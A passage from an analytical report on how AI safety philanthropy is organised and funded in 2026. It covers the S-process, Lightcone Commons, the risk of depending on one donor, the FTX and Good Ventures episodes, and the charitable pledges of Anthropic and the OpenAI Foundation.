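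The evaluators were also short of time. Mowshowitz reports that they faced more than 200 applications, even after the first filter, and were supposed to spend 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application if they read them all. He spent longer, as he had in earlier rounds, and still felt "starved for time". *SFF is very suboptimal*, by another recent evaluator, calls the process slow and bad for both applicants and evaluators. The evaluator still guesses that the grants achieve more than half of what a better system could have achieved with the same budget.

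The most serious dispute concerned grants that evaluators recommended but SFC declined to arrange. SFC claims the right to refuse when it thinks a grant's risks outweigh its benefits. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30–35 contested proposals, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). Early messages to evaluators described these organisations as a panel that could approve or veto grants. SFC now says this was a miscommunication and that the opinions were never binding.

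Ethan Ashkie, SFC's chief executive, acknowledged in September that the process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators", and that some recommended applications had not gone ahead through SFC. The company says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In October the fund withdrew a published recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements.

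SFC has a reasonable case for refusing some grants, since it bears some responsibility for what it helps to fund. But its refusals weaken the S-process's main attraction, which is that one enthusiastic evaluator can get a grant made despite everyone else's doubts. The choice of advisers is also awkward, because SFC invited organisations it had already worked with or recommended for funding, so established grantees were giving opinions on proposals in their own field. The four that agreed to be named include FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, where Tallinn is a board member, according to a photo caption in Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). SFC shares each organisation's opinion only with its own staff and the funders, which lets the advisers speak freely but makes it hard for an applicant to answer a particular critic.

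### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 as a version of the S-process that many funders could share. His team had helped build the original software. Lightcone Commons keeps the two basic rules of the S-process. Funders pay for what they value most, and those who want the same thing split the cost in proportion to their total budgets (Habryka, 2026). Suppose one funder has $1 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $3 million and would give it up to $150,000. They pay $25,000 and $75,000 of the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

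Evaluators on Lightcone Commons can ignore subjects they don't know, and applicants don't need a Speculation Grant. No evaluator or funder can block another funder's grant. Habryka can refuse to route a payment through his organisations, but the funder can still send the money directly. Under these rules, SFC's refusals would not have stopped a determined funder, but a funder with poor judgement would face fewer checks.

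Some people also receive budgets to make immediate grants. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the project is awarded more than that in the next round, the first $10,000 of the award goes back into that person's budget. Evaluators earn 2% of the money funders allocate on their advice, or $100,000 if that money totals $5 million. This gives them a financial reason to win funders' trust, whether through careful work or persuasion.

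The platform has new rules, but the main funders, Tallinn and Moskovitz, are familiar, and so are many of the evaluators. Manifund lists 15 confirmed evaluators, at least six of whom have worked for other funders discussed here. Zvi Mowshowitz, Nate Soares and Scott Alexander have evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Lowe Lundin heads the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, and Caleb Parikh advises it. Habryka worked on both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Yudkowsky, who first won Tallinn over, is also an evaluator.

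Lightcone Commons also imports current applications from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. This saves applicants work, but some of the same people may end up reading the same proposal at what looks like a different funder.

### Do new donors bring new judgement?

New donors could judge projects themselves, but relying on someone else's judgement takes much less time. Habryka estimates that a Lightcone funder needs about fifty hours to choose projects directly and about ten to decide which evaluators to trust. A funder who brings a trusted evaluator can finish in two or three hours after an introductory call. Mowshowitz expects many of the next big donors to be busy people from AI companies whose expertise lies elsewhere. Unless they bring their own evaluators, most will probably either hire an adviser or spend the ten hours deciding which evaluators to trust.

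The table shows who would choose for them, and to what extent those people come from the EA and rationality communities. The last column is a judgement based on the founders and the publicly named evaluators.

| Route | Source of money | Who chooses | Reliance on the EA and rationality network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna | Programme staff | High |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy clients | Advisers recommend; clients or fund staff decide | High |
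| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn and, in 2026, Moskovitz | Evaluators and funders, subject to SFC | Partial |
| Manifund | Many donors | Donors and regrantors | Partial |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Evaluators and funders | High |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | Its own staff | Unclear |

All four main routes rely on the network, two of them heavily. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the most mixed. Its listed evaluators for 2025 included Soares and Malo Bourgon, both from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, and Irene Solaiman, who works on AI's social effects. Habryka says Tallinn has a history of recruiting people with "quite different perspectives on the world".

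Who decides where the money goes depends more on a donor's choice of evaluators than on whether the donor is new. A wealthy newcomer who joins Longview adds money to the field but, at first, no new evaluators. Coefficient is moving into the same business. On 30 October 2026 it announced a managing director to expand its advice to major philanthropists, so its staff could end up guiding more of other people's money as well. Moskovitz, an established donor, is trying new evaluators, though the sums are still small beside Coefficient's budget.

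Donors outside EA can also draw on the same people. Schmidt Sciences, which the last section placed clearly outside the movement, lists JueYan Zhang on the advisory board of its AI safety programme. Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which uses Manifund's platform heavily. Consulting a specialist is sensible, but it gives one grantmaker a voice at Schmidt Sciences, the fund and Manifund.

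The Astralis Foundation is a partial counterexample. No single donor dominates its pooled fund, and it refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. It also has distinctive priorities, supporting AI safety work in Europe and in Asia, including China. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub. If its donors have little to do with EA, Astralis shows that a sizeable fund can raise money from outside the usual sources.

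Astralis has diversified its sources of money much more than it has diversified who decides how to spend it, because all those donors still rely on one team of about 12 people. It doesn't generally accept unsolicited requests, but it did open a call for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The partner for that call was Macroscopic, one of the broad group of EA-linked funders.

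### Shared expertise and repeated rejections

Donors have good reason to share evaluators. Habryka points out that applicants have an incentive to oversell themselves, that many of the best grants are small, and that it is often hard to tell how much more money an organisation could use. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation with Chen, he called philanthropy "one of the most cursed games". A donor working alone could easily fund a fraud or overlook an excellent but obscure researcher, while an experienced evaluator may already know the people involved.

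One funder's mistaken rejection can lead others to turn down the same applicant. Mowshowitz warns that regranting organisations tend to be conservative and "make correlated mistakes". He also says they worry about negative selection, presumably meaning that the applicants who reach them are the ones everybody else turned down. A funder with this worry will count an earlier rejection against an applicant, even if the first funder was wrong.

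Funders are more likely to all reject a good applicant when they rely on the same advice. Suppose, for illustration, that five funders each have a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. The chance that all five do so is about 3% if they decide independently and 50% if they all follow the same adviser. If they share a judgement half the time and decide independently otherwise, the chance is about 27%.

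But independence also gives bad projects more chances to be funded. If each of the five has a 10% chance of mistakenly funding a harmful project, the chance that at least one of them does is 41% when they decide independently and 10% when they all follow one adviser. SFC's refusals are a response to this second problem, while the S-process's willingness to back one enthusiastic evaluator is a response to the first. Which problem matters more depends on the project, since a dull research grant wastes some money but a reckless public campaign could damage the whole field.

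Most real funders publish the grants they make but not the applications they reject, so nobody can measure how often they repeat each other's mistakes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's tracks offer a little evidence that different judges reach different decisions. In 2024 the tracks split over the AI Futures Project, and the Freedom Track alone supplied the $135,000 recommended for a group called AGI Inherent Non-Safety.

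That evidence comes from the part of the system that handles the least money. If Coefficient and Longview both passed over Calder, it could still approach about 40 Speculators, the S-process evaluators and Manifund's regrantors. Any of them might see something the larger funders missed, but they would have far less money to offer.

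## What happens when a major donor fails or withdraws

When most of a field's money comes from one donor, many organisations could close at once if that donor loses a fortune, loses interest or faces prosecution, because every grantee would be looking for new money at the same time. Dependence can also do harm while the grants continue, because people who need the next grant have a reason not to criticise the donor or start work the donor might dislike.

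In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving concedes that it and Good Ventures provide a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropy, and that other funders could correct its blind spots. For example, it says that in 2024 it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and that it was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that research.

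Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. A grantee that limits Good Ventures to half of its budget can accept another dollar from it only after raising a dollar elsewhere, which creates an implicit match for outside donations. Partly for this reason, Coefficient claims it can usually point outside donors to grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Coefficient was trying to recruit donors and showed no calculation, so the multiple deserves some caution.

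Such a limit also makes small losses bigger. Suppose the hypothetical Calder Institute gets half of its $4 million budget from Good Ventures, the most its limit allows, and half from other donors. If the other donors cut their support by $500,000, Calder also has to turn away $500,000 from Good Ventures, so it loses $1 million.

### The FTX Future Fund, 2022

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with plans to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). AI safety was a fairly small part of this. Of the first $132 million in grants and investments, about $20 million went to work on AI and $34 million to effective altruism itself. Some of the $34 million presumably helped AI safety recruit.

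FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned. In a statement preserved by Longterm Wiki, they warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. There seems to be no public total for what it had paid by then, so we can't say how much of the $160 million reached grantees.

A promise of several years' support did not guarantee the money. The news organisation ProPublica had a grant from Building a Stronger Future, another foundation of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, but learned that the instalments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. ProPublica had other resources, and its leaders told staff that the work would continue. A young research group with no other donors could not have given its staff that assurance.

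Grantees also risked losing money they had already received. When a company goes bankrupt, the people winding it up can try to recover payments it made beforehand and share them among its creditors. Transformer reports such clawbacks of Future Fund grants but gives no total. According to Longterm Wiki's *EA Institutions' Response to the FTX Collapse*, the Alignment Research Center voluntarily returned $1.25 million, and the bankruptcy estate investigated $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety. However, the wiki's own source check marks both claims as unsupported.

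Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, invited applications from grantees who had lost their funding. It raised its bar for funding and looked for other major donors to help, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Open Philanthropy records $753,162 for individuals who had to change their career plans. It lists its grants to organisations separately, so the total it spent on the rescue is unclear.

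FTX tests only part of the argument that AI safety funding is fragile. It shows that a donor can collapse within days and leave promised instalments unpaid. But AI safety lost its newest big donor while its oldest still had money and could decide which of the stranded projects to save.

### Good Ventures narrows its giving, 2024

Good Ventures, the oldest donor, was the next to pull back, though on a much smaller scale. In 2024 it announced that it would leave several "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It also no longer planned to enter new causes in the near term. It said it had expanded too quickly and that its leaders lacked the time, and in some cases the conviction, to engage with every new area.

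Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the areas that Good Ventures would no longer fund. In *An update from Good Ventures*, a 2024 post on the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, named only research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could deserve moral concern. Commenters added wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare (including farmed shrimp) and gene editing. Oliver Habryka wrote that the new policy also ruled out grants to his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. He called the policy a blacklist of methods and associations rather than a shorter list of priorities, and Moskovitz agreed that it had needed "broad strokes".

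Good Ventures told the immediately affected grantees before the public, but it gave no timetable for the exits. Berger apologised to these grantees for the "negative surprise". One commenter thought the wording suggested the exit would be too quick, and argued that a responsible funder should leave slowly when it isn't leaving because of the quality of the work.

Other donors replaced some of the money. The Navigation Fund promised to sustain the insect welfare work of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, through 2026, but months after the announcement the organisation's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals still had no secure funding. Work on digital minds seems to have fared better, judging by Manifund's listings, which include a private Longview fund for the subject and name AI welfare among Macroscopic's interests.

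Good Ventures later partly changed its mind. In October 2025 Berger reported that it was open to funding digital minds again and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. In 2026 Moskovitz even joined the first funders of Habryka's Lightcone Commons. Grantees with large enough reserves could have waited for these reversals if they had known about them in advance.

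The exits probably affected more work than the 5% figure suggests. Habryka argued that people still receiving grants would become afraid to follow their reasoning to unpopular conclusions. Moskovitz accepted, based on Habryka's account, that there was "empirically a chilling effect" from his decisions, though he had not intended one and promised to try to reduce it. Nobody can measure this effect, because there is no record of the projects that nervous grantees never propose. But in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund dropped a recommended grant over the recipient's public statements, and even if the fund was right about those statements, its decision gives other applicants and grantees a concrete reason to be careful.

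Moskovitz's explanation shows why a willing donor with plenty of money might still withdraw. He said that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital", and that each new area used some of them up. In 2019 Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Local critics held Moskovitz responsible, although the grant was for unrelated work and he hadn't voted for Boudin. After enough episodes like this, he preferred to give up some good opportunities rather than answer for grants he didn't believe in.

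One commenter suggested that Good Ventures could give a large lump sum to an independent grantmaker, which could then support unusual work without asking permission. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would blame him for the grants anyway. Habryka agreed that they would, but still thought an endowment would have made the field's funding more diverse. Both could be right, since an endowment would protect grantees if the donor changed his mind but wouldn't protect him from criticism.

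Another commenter thought the withdrawal was healthy because the best of the abandoned projects would attract donors who fully believed in them. That can happen only if such donors exist. Berger himself called the field's reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophes.

### The Long-Term Future Fund, 2024–2026

A fund can also fail while it still has money. The Long-Term Future Fund gave away about $5–6 million a year through 2024, in 100–200 grants. Its public database lists $1.2 million in 20 grants for 2025 and $0.69 million in 13 grants for 2026, though a chart from EA Funds, its parent programme, shows $1.52 million for 2026. When the managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing the fund, it still held about $3.7 million, more than it had paid out in the previous year and a half.

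The fund was short of people. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the departing lead explains that the managers had other work they thought more useful, and that many other grantmakers now served the field. The fund relied mainly on people who made grants alongside doing research or running organisations, so it suffered when their main work became more demanding. It also belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and its grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects created legal work and sometimes reputational risk for the Centre. The lead limited the grants he would consider to suit the Centre's needs.

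About $2.8 million of the balance is going to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million is seed money for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging a little over $40,000 and totalling just under $35 million. The new fund plans to support the same kind of early-stage projects, typically with grants below $150,000. By 1 November it had published no grants and was still trying to raise money beyond its seed funding.

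BlueDot Impact had meanwhile become a much larger source of small grants. It had paid out $9.15 million in 1,276 grants by 1 November, almost all in 2026, and applicants to its quickest programme get a decision in about five days. People looking for a first grant are therefore probably better off than in 2024. But more small grants now depend on Coefficient, which gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years and, in September 2026, handed it a career grants programme, with money to support it.

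Small donors who use Giving What We Can have also lost two funds in the same year. The charity says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it can't rely on its assessment of the first fund when judging its replacement, because the team and scope have changed. The second, Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, is closing.

### The 2026 table without Moskovitz

For the field's largest donor, the removal test means taking all of Moskovitz's money out of the funding table for 2026.

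Without Moskovitz's money, Coefficient's whole row disappears, along with his $29 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $5 million in Lightcone Commons. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient, forecast about $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures itself. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says the organisation is on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building, with biosecurity counted separately. The row therefore probably contains less money for biological risks than the earlier cautious estimate allowed for.

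The last column counts only what the remaining funders had reported by 1 November. A dash means that there is no usable figure.

| Funder | Expected in 2026, $ million | Without Moskovitz | Reported by 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 250 | 130 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 200 | 200 | – |
| Macroscopic | 100 | 100 | – |
| Astralis Foundation | 100 | 100 | 60 |
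| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 64 | 35 | 34 |
| Lightcone Commons | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 40 | 40 | – |
| Schmidt Sciences | 20 | 20 | – |
| BlueDot, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and Transformative AI Fund | 33 | 33 | 18 |
| **Total** | **1,852** | **818** | **282** |

If the plans for 2026 come true, AI safety could lose its biggest donor and still have $818 million in philanthropic money, more than the whole field's $566 million in 2025. The $818 million is 44% of the planned total, whereas removing Coefficient from the 2025 table leaves 28%.

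The last column is less reassuring. It is too low, because Longview and Macroscopic have surely given something, but it also includes $130 million that the OpenAI Foundation was still finalising in June and Lightcone's estimate for a round whose results it hasn't published. The true figure for 2026 is between $282 million and $818 million, and most of the difference is money that donors have only planned to give.

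Moskovitz's departure might also reduce other people's giving. When Lightcone Commons launched, Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that other funders provided $10 million. Without Moskovitz's $5 million, the other pledges listed at launch came to about $9.3 million, so his absence could have put Tallinn's $10 million in doubt too. Tallinn's condition would probably have been met eventually, because two of the other pledges were minimums and the round later grew a great deal.

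The remaining funders also could not easily take over Coefficient's largest grants. It is giving Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. That is at least $35 million a year, about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round would have without Moskovitz. Even if every remaining funder increased its giving by a quarter, together they would add about $205 million, which would replace only a fifth of the loss.

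### An organisation that loses 80% of its income

Suppose that Calder now gets $3.2 million of its $4 million budget from one donor, and the donor leaves. Its runway is the number of months it could operate on the money it already holds. Because the other donors still pay 20% of the bills, the cash lasts a little longer than that:

months at full spending = runway ÷ share of the budget lost

The table assumes that the donor gives no notice. The third column shows how much cash Calder would have left if it made no cuts for nine months, a plausible wait for a new large donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund took more than five months in 2026 just to get from its application deadline to its recommendations. The last column assumes that Calder cuts staff at once, pays no severance and finds no new donor.

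| Runway when the donor leaves | Months at full spending | Cash after nine months | Staff it could keep for 18 months, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months ($2 million) | 7.5 | $0.4 million short | 10 |
| 12 months ($4 million) | 15 | $1.6 million | 17 |
| 24 months ($8 million) | 30 | $5.6 million | 20 |

With six months of runway, Calder has to decide almost immediately whether to lay off half its staff or risk not finding a new donor in time. With 12 months, it can look for a donor for most of a year before making large cuts. With 24, it can keep operating as before and has time to approach slower funders, such as governments.

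A long runway helps most when Calder is the only organisation in trouble. If the same donor leaves the whole field and other funders replace a fifth of the money, Calder's permanent income is $1.44 million, enough for seven staff. Calder will eventually shrink to that size whether it started with six months of cash or 24. The larger reserve gives staff more time to finish projects and find other jobs.

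Runway here includes only cash, because an instalment that the departing donor has promised for next April may never arrive, as ProPublica learned from its own experience. Clawbacks can shorten the runway further. If Calder held $2 million and had to return $1 million to a bankrupt donor's creditors, it would run out of money in less than four months.

### Patience, staff time and the growth since FTX

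Large donors can offer security that small ones rarely can. Coefficient is giving Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave over the previous four. FAR.AI advertised its many funders, but Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces a record of a three-year, $28.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy in September 2025. That is more than the $25 million assumed earlier, and it would be roughly nine-tenths of the commitments FAR.AI announced. FAR.AI depends heavily on one donor, but that donor's three-year promise may let it plan better than a dozen annual grants would.

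How well a donor's existing promises protect grantees depends on why the donor leaves. A bankrupt donor can't keep them, but one who loses interest usually will, as far as we can tell from 2024, when Good Ventures cut a small part of its giving and no whole programmes. Good Ventures' founders also aim to spend down their fortune within their lifetimes, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, so grantees probably have decades to prepare for that.

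Having more donors doesn't reduce the average loss either. Suppose each donor has a 5% chance of leaving in a given year. If one donor provides 80% of Calder's budget, Calder has a 5% chance of losing that 80%. If eight donors provide 10% each, it has a 34% chance of losing at least one of them. The expected loss is 4% of the budget in both cases. But Calder could cover a 10% cut for years from a six-month reserve, while losing 80% would force it to halve its staff. Having eight donors helps less if a single event, such as a fall in AI company valuations, would hurt several of them.

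Those eight donors would also take up more staff time. A commenter on the Good Ventures announcement pointed out that nonprofits often receive $200,000 for work that costs $200,000, which leaves nothing for finding other donors, while sales and marketing may make up 20–60% of a fast-growing company's costs. The commenter suggested that 20–40% of Open Philanthropy's money could go towards this kind of growth. At that rate, Calder would spend $640,000 to $1.28 million of its main grant on fundraising, enough to fund three to six of its 20 posts. That seems too much to spend only to insure against losing a donor. It would make more sense if the new donors also supported other organisations.

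Some grantees have tried to diversify their funding and failed, so an organisation with a single large donor hasn't necessarily been careless. In the recruitment post's comments, a Coefficient grantmaker listed failed attempts to diversify as one reason good organisations still have funding gaps, since money from other sources is scarcer than Coefficient's.

The best evidence against the fragility argument is that AI safety kept growing after FTX collapsed, as the yearly totals from 2023 onwards show. Coefficient Giving reports that its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than twice what the Future Fund had awarded in total by September 2022.

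But much of that growth came from the donor whose loss would now do the most damage. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that when FTX arrived, the field had seemed to be gaining momentum towards having many large donors, but that it no longer felt that way. More donors have arrived since then, and in 2026 they could cushion a loss better than anyone could have in 2024, but they are still not set up to rescue another funder's grantees. After FTX failed, stranded grantees could apply to Open Philanthropy. If Coefficient's money stopped, the two largest funders left in the table would be the OpenAI Foundation, which has no application route for AI safety work, and Longview, which had no open call on 1 November.

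## Money from Anthropic, OpenAI and their staff

The most obvious replacement for Moskovitz's money is the new wealth of people who own shares in AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. That is more than 20 times what AI safety donors plan to give in 2026, but the projection covers all causes, and the public record shows very little of the new money reaching AI safety organisations so far.

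### How a share becomes a grant

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, and several things have to happen before a share pays for anyone's research.

1. The share vests, which means that the employee has worked at the company long enough to keep it.
2. The employee finds a buyer. This is hard while a company is private, although Transformer reports that Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. After a stock market listing, anyone can buy.
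3. The lock-up ends. This is a period after a listing when insiders have agreed not to sell. Some Anthropic staff could sell part of their holdings on the first day, and further releases follow the company's earnings announcements, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Many staff can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, KSL reports.
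4. The employee gives the shares to a charity, often one that holds them in a donor-advised fund until the employee recommends grants. Anthropic works with several providers of these funds, including one called Daffy.
5. Anthropic matches the gift with shares of its own, from a class called Class N common stock.
6. The fund sells the shares, and the donor recommends a grant to a working charity.

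Suppose that Mara, an invented Anthropic employee, pledges 10,000 vested shares. At the listing price of $83 they are worth $830,000, and a one-for-one match would bring her account to $1.66 million. If she has to wait until spring and the price falls by 80% before then, the account will receive $332,000, including the match. She can't take the shares back once they are in the account, but she can leave the money there for years. If she recommends giving a tenth of the $1.66 million to the Calder Institute each year, Calder gets $166,000 a year, about 4% of its budget.

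Other donors have begun planning around the delay. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman, who directs a detection programme at the nonprofit SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that if a lot of money will reach the same charities next year, an individual donor's dollars are worth more now.

### Anthropic's listing and its promises

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share and raised $93.5 billion, the largest listing on record, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). At that price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion on a "fully diluted" count, which includes shares that staff and others are due to receive, and about a quarter less on a count of only the shares already issued.

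Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic shares slip 5% after record $107.3 billion IPO*). On 24 November they closed at $81.91, below the listing price for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*). Over those three trading sessions, the value of the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth fell from about $131 billion to $111 billion. The loss was about 11 times what AI safety donors expect to give in 2026.

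The founders can also change their minds, since their pledges are voluntary and revocable, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The Straits Times reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold shares worth just over $280 million to the banks that ran the listing. Each sale was roughly 1.4% of an average founder's holding, and selling shares doesn't commit them to giving away the proceeds. KSL mentions only one forthcoming gift from a founder, to Trump Accounts, a children's savings programme.

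Separately, Anthropic said on 18 October that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a limited liability company it will wholly own. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. At the listing price, 5% is worth $75 billion on the fully diluted count or about $56 billion on the narrower one. Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* reported in October that shareholders still had to approve the fund. It was also unclear whether Anthropic would issue new shares for the fund and how the fund would turn its shares into cash.

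Anthropic will own the fund, so shares moved into it will stay under the company's control. Anthropic hasn't reserved any of the fund for AI safety, although it has warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says the fund might, for example, donate to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or help with AI's effects on jobs. It has ruled out lobbying and political giving, so the fund couldn't pay for campaigns to pass AI laws.

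The matching programme may be very large, though it gets less attention than the founders' pledges. About half of Anthropic's employees take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic says the fund, the founders' pledges and the matching programme together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to public purposes. Subtracting the first two leaves 5–7.5% of the company for staff pledges and matches, depending on how one counts the shares. At the listing price, that is worth $57–113 billion.

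These are rough inferences from rounded figures, and other totals are much lower. TechCrunch put the total commitments at $156 billion, according to Dagens PS, while 20% of $1.5 trillion is $300 billion. Neither number is reliable enough for a charity to plan its budget around.

### The OpenAI Foundation's missing list

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept about 26% of OpenAI when the company restructured in October 2025. A tax filing valued the foundation's holdings at $167 billion at the end of that year, making it the largest American charity by assets, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

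Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The foundation's 26% stake would be worth about $325 billion, though new investors have probably reduced that percentage. The stake is hard to spend because the foundation began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand and OpenAI doesn't plan to list before 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*.

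The foundation's record in AI safety is short. In 2024 it gave away about $7.6 million, including $1 million to the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2025 it gave about $41 million, but $40.5 million of that seems to have gone to community organisations.

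It has promised far more. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", its name for work on reducing AI's risks. In March 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion that year across all its programmes. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million of AI resilience grants and would name them soon.

By late September the foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report that Manifund cites. By early December it had approved $1 billion over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. The foundation has therefore met its $1 billion goal, which it measures by approved agreements rather than payments.

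The December news included new totals but apparently still no list of AI resilience grants. The foundation has been more open about its other programmes. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and described several recipients. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 community nonprofits. The delay may simply be due to a small staff, since the AI resilience team had only three publicly named members and called itself "still small" in August. Until a list appears, nobody outside the foundation can tell how much of the $130 million is for AI safety in the usual sense.

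If the foundation divided $130 million equally among the programme's four areas (biological defences, cyber defences, model safety and young people), model safety would get about $33 million, rather than the $250 million projected for 2026 in Manifund's table. Using the smaller figure would lower the share of 2026 funding from donors clearly outside effective altruism from 15% to about 4%.

### Pledged, transferred and granted

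The table values Anthropic's shares at the listing price.

| Source | Pledged | Transferred | Granted | Reserved for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | No public total | No public total | Nothing announced |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $56–75 billion | No confirmed transfer | Nothing announced | Nothing announced |
| Anthropic staff, with company matching | Perhaps $57–113 billion | No public total | No public total | Nothing announced |
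| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Holds shares and rights worth $167 billion at the end of 2025 | $1 billion approved; hundreds of millions paid | More than $130 million for AI resilience, not yet final in June |

Some of Anthropic's staff have surely given to AI safety, but donor-advised funds can hide their names, which may explain the blanks. Even a small part of these sums would transform the field, since the AI safety funding planned for 2026 equals 1.7% of the founders' pledge.

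### Do the new donors bring independence from EA?

Four of Anthropic's seven founders (Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and Ben Mann) have documented ties to effective altruism. Forbes estimated that each founder owned about the same share of the company, so those four hold roughly $64 billion of the founders' $112 billion. On the broad definition, more than half of the founders' money is therefore EA-linked, regardless of whom they hire as advisers.

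Few of Anthropic's staff as a whole appear to be involved in effective altruism. The Financial Times counted more than 60 current and former employees who had promised at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, Dagens PS reports. That is equivalent to about 1% of Anthropic's workforce of about 5,300. Nearly 30 employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, a tiny minority of the staff, though more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined. The matching programme would have more than 2,600 participants if half the staff took part, and most of them could be interested in ordinary causes such as universities, hospitals or local charities.

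Headcounts understate the pledgers' importance, though, because two of them are founders with about $20 billion each. A donor's choice of adviser could matter more than the donor's own beliefs. Transformer lists Coefficient, Longview, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as well placed to receive the money, but Astralis probably isn't, because it refuses donations from employees of major AI companies. Coefficient openly seeks donors who can give more than $250,000 a year, and its staff would choose those donors' grants too.

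Charities are also courting the advisers. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told KSL that he had met a couple of Anthropic employees but that his relationships with philanthropic advisers were perhaps more important. Berger says he doesn't expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in distributing the new money.

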